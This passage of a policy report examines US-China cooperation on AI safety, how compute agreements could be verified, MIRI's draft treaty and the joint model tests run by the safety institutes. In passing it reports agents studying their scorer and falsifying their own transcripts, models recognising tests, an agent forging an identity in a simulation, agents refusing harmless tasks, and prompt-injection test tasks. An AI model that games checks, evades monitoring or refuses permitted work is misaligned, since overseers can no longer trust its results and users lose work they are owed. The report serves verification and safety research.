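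The Americans also had a working lock to share, whereas nobody has a general alignment method. Two governments that decided to cooperate would have to find one first, and joint research reveals far more about each side's skills and plans than handing over a finished design does. Unlike a warhead, an AI system might also try to defeat its safeguards by studying them, as the July agents tried to study their scorer. A lock design that was safe to publish in 1962 stayed useful afterwards, but a published AI safeguard may end up in the next model's training data.

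Barriers around a model resemble the lock more closely than training methods do. A company could explain how it isolates test computers, or how quickly staff must respond to an alarm, without revealing how it trains its models. Such exchanges would help both countries contain a misaligned system.

### What scientists from both countries would study

Scientists have gone further than governments in agreeing what research the world needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It covered how to assess an AI system's risks, build a trustworthy system, and control it once it is in use. The 2026 edition, with participants from 13 countries, added society's resilience as a fourth field because misuse and malfunctions had become more common despite efforts to prevent them.

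Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen served on the 2026 steering committee with Bengio. Contributors came from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes took part, but no American government agency appears on the list of contributors.

Several of the priorities concern loss of control, including designing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results weren't reliable evidence of its alignment. American and Chinese developers both need a solution, and research on why models notice tests seems fairly safe to share. Sharing the finished tests is riskier, because a model that has seen them in training will recognise them.

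Another priority is to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it. Besides sharing research, rivals might need to promise each other not to adopt methods that make this reasoning unreadable. If a future method let models reason faster in a form nobody could read, a developer that refused to use it would fall behind unless its competitors refused too.

The scientists also want ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, since developers are automating more of their oversight. Friedman and Mundie's adjudicator would depend on this research.

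Besides risk standards and evaluations, the 2026 edition lists certain verification mechanisms as suitable for cooperation between competitors. Its assessment of evaluations is more optimistic than that of Bucknall and colleagues, whom it cites. The two works agree on verification and standards, but this is not independent confirmation because they share contributors. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer of the Singapore document and a co-author of the risk assessment, and Ben Bucknall contributed to both. The Singapore scientists make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which a company would probably say includes its best training methods.

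### What the two governments already have in common

Officials may not accept what scientists agree on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

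| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, scholars and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
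| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; legal liability; trial schemes |

The strong overlap on reliability is good for alignment, at least in its everyday form. The American standards agency NIST defines reliability as performing as required without failure, and Chinese officials use the word in much the same way. A company that sells an accounting agent in either country has to care about reliability, whatever its views on superintelligence.

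China and America sometimes use similar words for different concerns about dangerous capabilities. A Chinese safety benchmark tested whether models would discuss hazardous chemicals, but listed this under illegal content, beside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already could. A model that refuses to name a poison might pass the Chinese test and still give a skilled chemist useful advice. Siddiqui and colleagues also found some Chinese concern about models that act on their own, copy themselves or escape human control, but far more discussion of these risks in America.

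The comparison is now dated on both sides. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which has since been rescinded. Chinese officials and Party journals have since written much more about loss of control, so China may now emphasize that subject more than the comparison found, and the United States less. The results also depend partly on interpretation. Two researchers judged each case of overlap separately and discussed their disagreements, but the team didn't measure how consistently its members had marked the passages.

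Even so, the recommendations fit the risk ratings quite well. Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss which dangerous skills developers should test for, which limits must not be crossed, and how to keep powerful models from terrorists. They would leave ordinary product safety to international standards bodies. Governments can agree on what to test without teaching each other how to test it, so they could coordinate on the most sensitive dangers before they were ready to collaborate on them. But the team points out that the subjects two countries agree on aren't necessarily the ones they most need to discuss.

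### The researchers who already work together

Some of this collaboration has gone on for years with little help from either government. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI research more than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of American researchers' foreign co-authors and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete figures. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and the number of joint papers doesn't measure their importance.

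Universities and governments already have rules for such work. American researchers may have to check whether a partner is under sanctions or has military links, and whether export controls cover the technology. These rules are mostly about who the partner is and what the research could be used for. Few of them would lead anyone to ask whether a safety technique would also make models more capable, a question the four risks are meant to raise.

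The joint papers also show the limits of academic contact. A professor in Beijing and another in California can publish a better test for deception without a government summit, but neither has the details of how a frontier model was trained. If a company discovers how to keep an agent within its limits for weeks, the professors will have to wait for the company to share the method, which the US government may have asked it not to do.

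## Could each side check that the other keeps an agreement?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Fox News in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any commitment on AI. He said this made China unlike the Soviet Union during the Cold War. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

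Sacks also doubts that China wants an agreement. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces a post in which he called China "very unlikely to join" one. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he predicted that China would "race ahead" if America paused. Verification would partly address his doubts, since a pause that the United States could check would depend less on China's good faith. On the Chinese side, the Associated Press quotes a social-media account linked to state media that wanted the United States to show first that its safety rules worked on its own companies.

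While he was still Trump's AI adviser, Sacks was more optimistic about one kind of check. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it is "very easy" to verify that server racks are where they should be, since they are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. Both remarks could be true, because a rack is hard to hide, but someone looking at it can't tell whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

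### Four promises, from easiest to hardest

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size. A developer who breaks this rule to train a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Foreign intelligence services can look for all of these without knowing anything about the model.

If the agreement also requires certain tests before deployment, satellites cannot show whether they were done. An inspector would have to repeat the tests or have good reason to trust the record of them, and either way the developer would have to give someone access to the model.

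Checking that the developer deploys the model it tested is harder still, because a model is a file and a company could test a cautious version and deploy another. An inspector could test the public product, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's questions and fake the answers. Testing the public product also doesn't cover models that a government uses in secret, for instance for hacking. Even an honest developer keeps retraining its models, and after each change someone has to decide whether the old test results still apply.

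Alignment is the hardest to check. An inspector could ask for the training data and code, repeat parts of the training, and see whether the results match. But Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch large uses of compute. They think an inspector could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could change the remainder with few chips. Both alignment training and the extra training that undoes it can fit inside that remainder. Even a developer who applied the agreed method might end up with a misaligned model, and no accepted test would show it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) offers only an initial sketch of how to verify that frontier developers follow a safety case, which is a lower standard than alignment.

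So Sacks is closest to being right about the promise that matters most to people who want to solve alignment together. But a country has more reason of its own to keep that promise than to keep a limit on training, just as the Soviet Union had its own reasons to lock its warheads. It would gain much more by secretly breaking the training limit. The danger is that a developer in a hurry will skimp on alignment, and the checks described below would mostly fail to catch that.

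### What each method can find

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, study how to catch a state determined to cheat by using thousands of chips for several months. Such a state could lie about what its known data centres are doing or build a secret one. It would need only one gap, so a set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check, three based on technology and three on people.

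The table draws on their work and on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The entries on intrusiveness are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small sites; what a site is computing | Low | Yes |
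| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips already sold or smuggled | Moderate | Feasible, but no joint system |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips at a suspected site | Sites nobody suspects | High | Yes, for nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Reports on compute use, with meters and reruns | Gaps between declared and real use | Runs small enough to fit in the margin of error | Moderate to high | Needs research |
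| Features built into chips | What each chip has run | Chips that lack them or that someone has hacked | High, unless the data stay encrypted | Early versions, probably hackable |
| Protected evaluation | How a declared model does on agreed tests | Hidden models; faults the tests don't cover | Low, if the protection holds | Pilot project |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Small or very loyal teams | High for the staff | Could start quickly |

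### Finding the chips

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, gives off a lot of heat and needs transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. A government could disguise one as another business that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, but an inspector who went inside would know immediately. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters for hidden data centres.

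Smaller sites are much harder to find, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips rather than trying to detect rogue data centres. The supply chain is unusually narrow, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines and Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. Their legal status in Taiwan would be delicate because Beijing claims the island, but Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors without having joined the treaty they enforce.

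Factory records can't account for chips that are already missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought the equivalent of 100,000 to a million Nvidia H100 chips into China. China also has a growing chip industry. An agreement that counted only new chips would therefore leave a large stock unmonitored, and each government would suspect the other of holding more of it.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

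A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days of work available in 90 days. The company that runs it might report that it used 600,000 to train one model and 250,000 to serve customers, and that the chips were idle for the remaining 50,000. On the figures in the draft treaty, 50,000 chip-days would be more than enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from the end of 2024. Inspectors might attach power meters to check that the chips were really idle, but the meters would have to be accurate, because 50,000 chip-days is less than 6 per cent of the total.

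They also need to check the 850,000 chip-days that the company did report. They could pick random pieces of the training run, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this method. A cheater might design data or code that passes the spot check while hiding other work, and the same model can give slightly different answers when rerun.

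Some of the evidence could come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software is an approved version. That software can log what the chip does and sign the log with a key that the owner can't read, which would let an inspector detect forgeries. The log could also record which model the chip was using to serve customers, so that an inspector could compare it with the model that was tested.

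Several companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced related security features, but Baker and colleagues expect the current ones to be hackable. A government that owns the chips can spend years taking them apart in its own laboratories. Washington and Beijing also have little reason to trust monitoring data from chips made by the other country's own companies. One alternative is to intercept data on the cables between chips, using devices that both countries have examined. Some versions would work with existing chips, though nobody has yet shown that they can withstand a determined state.

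As a cruder option, inspectors could insist on slow cables between chips in a data centre that is only supposed to serve customers. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Slow cables wouldn't reveal anyone's data, but they would stop working as a safeguard if researchers learned to train large models over them.

### Testing a model without seeing it

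A company won't hand its model's parameters to a rival's inspectors, and the inspectors won't reveal their tests, because the company could train the model to pass them. Confidential computing, another security feature of some chips, may solve both problems.

Both sides first read the program that will run the test and agree that it does nothing else. The company supplies the encrypted model, and the inspectors supply encrypted questions. The chip decrypts the model and questions only for that program, runs the test and produces a signed result. The result can be as short as "pass" or "fail", which leaves almost no room to smuggle out the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

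A pilot among friendly organisations is much easier than a Chinese test of an American model. Even with perfect protection, the inspectors would learn only how the model did on the test questions, and it may behave differently outside the test. A protected evaluation could therefore show that a developer ran the agreed tests but still be poor evidence that the model was safe.

### People who talk

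A secret project with thousands of chips needs builders, cooling technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might tell someone. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the quickest methods to set up because they don't need new technology. Intelligence agencies already look for such people, but they would share what they learn less readily, and a third country would find it hard to confirm.

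How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in either country who reports a secret military project to a foreign inspector could face prison for treason. Scher and colleagues want governments to protect such people and their families from retaliation and to offer them asylum, which might persuade a few to come forward. Whistleblowers are also less likely to reveal that a company skipped part of its alignment training, because perhaps only a dozen people would know.

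### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at MIRI, which thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use. The draft shows what full verification would require.

The limits are in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. Developers could train freely up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need permission, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover training on a scale that companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training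 it.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to list these sites. Before a run in the middle band could start, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site, review the code and data, and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

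An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Below it, a technical body would set detailed rules and coordinate monitoring, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits alone for 30 days.

If a member cheated, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The same measures would apply to countries outside the treaty. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips.

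Surprise inspections look like the weakest part of MIRI's draft. They require the Council's consensus, so on a two-member Council, China and America could each veto inspections on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. A veto would at least give the other side some information. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating. But under MIRI's draft, a suspicious government would then have to choose between doing nothing and taking hostile action, with little evidence to go on.

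### Hidden sites

Scher and colleagues calculate how long a secret cluster would take to reach the banned level and estimate how easily intelligence services could find it.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy to find |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult |
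| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the treaty in less than two weeks, and nobody knows whether the other side would find it. The low limit still provides some safety margin, because the same site would need more than three years to carry out a run a hundred times larger, during which staff could reveal it or suppliers could be caught.

Governments can also only agree to what they can check. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect. An AI agreement could start with sites of more than 10,000 chips. MIRI considers phasing in smaller sites later, but worries that the delay would give states time to hide chips.

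### Training with less compute

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 today, and the inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. A single discovery can also cut the computation needed suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of seven.

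Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Governments would prohibit or closely monitor research that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. In the draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models, so keeping track of them may be feasible.

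Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. The restrictions could also cover alignment research, since it often makes models more capable. The technical body could let such work continue under monitoring, but it would then decide which alignment research is allowed worldwide.

Baker and colleagues have a less ambitious aim. They doubt that anyone can permanently stop a given capability from spreading, so they would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI while governments prepare defences against coming capabilities. Gains in efficiency are less of a problem for this approach, but it only works if the defences are ready in time.

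MIRI's plan may also be out of date in one respect. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. If Amodei is right that they have since begun to do so, inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder and more invasive. The models might also interfere with the checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that resist highly capable AI, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had already falsified their own transcripts.

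### Inspectors as spies

An inspector at a data centre may learn trade secrets or which buildings to target in a war. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that encrypted tests could protect the more valuable secrets inside the models.

MIRI's draft offers less protection for confidential information. Inspectors couldn't remove data from a site, but they would see the training code, and the technical body would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. This may be tolerable during a halt, when developers could use only techniques that both governments had approved. If frontier training continued, as most proposals for testing or pacing assume, inspectors would see each company's newest methods. An agreement that allowed this would need protected evaluation much more than MIRI's does,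 and the governments would have to wait for protected evaluation to mature or accept weaker checks.

Governments could also misuse the monitoring at home, for example to control researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse. That is a fair reply if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it is less persuasive if the alternative is a narrower agreement that monitors only the largest data centres.

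### What the Americans and Soviets did in 1988

Sacks is right that the United States could verify much of what the Soviet Union did, but it had to learn how. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty didn't come into force for 16 years, largely because the Americans weren't satisfied that they could check Soviet compliance. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant earthquake sensors, but the same explosion produces stronger or weaker signals depending on the rock, and they knew much less about the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than at their own in Nevada.

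The solution was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. That August, Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion called Kearsarge at the Nevada test site. In September, American scientists did the same at a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable at a speed that showed how powerful the explosion was. By comparing this measurement with readings from distant sensors, each country could judge the other's later tests more accurately. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for checking, and the treaty came into force.

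Neither side had to trust the other first or reveal its warhead designs. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar. At a Chinese data centre, the operators would train a small model that both sides had agreed on, while American engineers used their own power meters and network devices to estimate what the chips were doing. Then they would swap roles in the United States. In later rounds the hosts should try to hide a second training run, because testing only with honest operators would reveal little about whether the checks can catch cheating. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the checks. Rivals could also develop the checks through joint research.

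The comparison is limited because training methods and chips change every year, while the rock under a test site stays the same. The engineers would therefore have to keep repeating the experiment. The experiment would also help much more with limits on training than with alignment. Still, neither government would have to slow its AI development or reveal a frontier model to take part, and both would have measurements to discuss afterwards.

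## Which international bodies work on AI safety today?

The United States and China both take part in several bodies that discuss AI safety, but none of those bodies can test a frontier model or give orders to developers. The institutes that have technical staff and access to models work together in a network that includes the United States but has never included China.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives. Its 40 members come from every region of the world, serve for three years and don't answer to any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

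American and Chinese scientists both sit on the panel, although the American government opposed the panel and voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one in 2027. It found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. Bengio went further in the panel's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that evidence of deceptive behaviour was growing and that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, with or without a malicious user. The report and his remarks strongly suggest that alignment remains unsolved.

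Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. More than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines exist worldwide, but people rarely test whether these work, according to *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

The panel itself can do little about either problem. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel reviews other people's research and can't require a company to hand over a model or an incident log. If OpenAI hadn't published its records of the Hugging Face attack, the panel could not have obtained them.

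Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that scientists on such panels need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments won't use their work unless it also fits political realities. The American vote suggests the second condition will be harder to meet. China's support is easier to win, since its leaders have asked for years for AI rules under the UN.

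Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Companies, academics and campaigners were also invited, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Any UN member can take part, including the United States and China. But the General Assembly designed the meeting to end with a summary by its co-chairs, which can record what governments said without committing them to anything. The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

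The Trump administration is unlikely to let the Dialogue become anything stronger. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It also listed unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk.

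In the declaration, three years before Trump's "joint guardrails", both governments accepted in writing that misaligned AI could be dangerous. They promised only to study the risks together and to develop their own policies.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed | Did not sign |
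| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul summit produced the promise that comes closest to a condition on deployment. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, agreed to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below it. The commitment is voluntary, and each company sets its own level and judges whether it has crossed that level.

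After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. The hosts called the Paris meeting an "action" summit and the New Delhi one an "impact" summit, and both meetings gave more attention to investment and access. This made the meetings larger and probably easier for both powers to attend, but less useful for getting them to agree on how to control AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

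Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to manage its risks. Bengio also chairs the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. About 30 countries nominated advisers to the first edition, including the United States and China, whose nominee was Yi Zeng. The American government did not endorse the second edition.

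Like the UN panel's work, the report is written without special access to models and makes no rules. The two overlap a good deal. The report is more narrowly about safety, which makes it more useful to people working on alignment, while the panel has a mandate from the whole UN.

### The institutes and their new names

The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Several other governments followed, and in November 2024 the institutes met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

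In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The announcement from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a new focus on the science of measuring AI. Britain became the network's coordinator.

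In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remains part of the standards agency NIST and is supposed to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Its tests focus on risks that officials consider demonstrable, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

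Lutnick also gave CAISI two tasks that make it an awkward partner for China. It assesses foreign AI systems for security flaws and malign influence, and it defends American companies against what Washington considers burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI also ran the test that found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. Beijing has some reason to see CAISI as a competitor, though the test may well have been fair.

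The network's members differ greatly in what they can do. Britain's institute, usually called UK AISI, has had a budget of around £66 million a year, while Congress gave the American institute about $10 million in 2024. Both have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. The network can't give its other members that access, because the individual institutes made the agreements.

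### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests of AI models, all meant mainly to find out how institutes in different countries could test a model and get comparable results.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking skills | Agents: leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Institutes that ran models | Singapore, UK, US | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |
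| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several, unnamed |
| Languages in the main tests | 14 | 10 | 9 |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. All three first showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Even so, their results differed by more than five percentage points.

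The three teams met every week, exchanged their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two small choices (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of space for its reasoning, so a model could solve a problem and still get no credit. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

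A reading test produced a larger gap that wasn't due to a bug. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so the test showed whether the model would invent one. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other teams kept theirs basic.

| Team | Instructions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
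| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

If a treaty had required a score of 75 on this test before deployment, the same model would have failed in London and passed in Singapore and Washington, even though nobody cheated. An agreement on testing would have to settle the instructions, the number of examples, the length of the answers and the scoring software, as well as the questions and the pass mark. Bessent's exchange of testing practices with China could need many meetings to work through details like these.

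These were also friendly governments testing a model that anyone can download. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about a score, each side would have to decide whether the other had made a mistake or was lying, and they might be unwilling to exchange code to find out.

### The same question in ten languages

For the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of how well safeguards work in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, including questions about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated them in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese, to see whether different computer set-ups changed the results.

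Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that one of the two models they tested gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time on average and the other 74 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English safeguards did worse than those in some other languages.

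An AI judge marked the answers, and people who spoke each language checked its marks. The reviewers disagreed with the judge in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, the model had given a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test needed and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought the detailed advice encouraged the user to go ahead.

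This is a problem for any plan to have one AI supervise another, including Friedman and Mundie's adjudicator. It also makes countries harder to compare, because if the judge is more easily fooled in one language, a model may look safer in that language only because nobody has noticed its failures.

Canada's tests in Cantonese show that even a perfectly translated prompt may not test the same thing in another country. The Canadian team wrote its prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law and with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and some prompts meant to be malicious no longer were. A joint American and Chinese test would have the same problem on a larger scale, especially with political questions. Results would be easier to compare on a task such as breaking into a server, where success doesn't depend on local law.

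Britain led a test of that kind in the same exercise. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a French set that the institutes kept private. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Britain's Inspect software. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, says this made the results quicker to review than in the first exercise. The institutes learned to work this way in three months, and there is no obvious reason a Chinese institute couldn't learn it too.

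### Agents are harder to compare

The third exercise tested agents, so it came closer to the problem that caused the break-ins of 2026. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents' tools, such as email or a bank account, were simulated, so their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

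Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the better agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent. These results look much worse than those for chatbots, though the models and tasks were different. Not all the failures were harmful, since they included refusals of harmless tasks and some technical failures to complete them. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore combines harmful behaviour with incompetence, and a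 more capable model could score higher without being better aligned.

Translation caused errors that looked like differences in safety. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, so the tool stopped working. AI judges also did worse with agents than they had with chatbots. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, someone asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless.

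A few agents seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for an American Social Security number, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. The testers can't know whether it would have refused if it had believed the application was real. More realistic tools may help for a while, but more capable models will probably get better at telling that they're fake.

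Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office were the only members that ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's role as contributing technical expertise. All three began with the same settings, then changed them to see which ones affected the results.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the text each agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in their virtual computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed.

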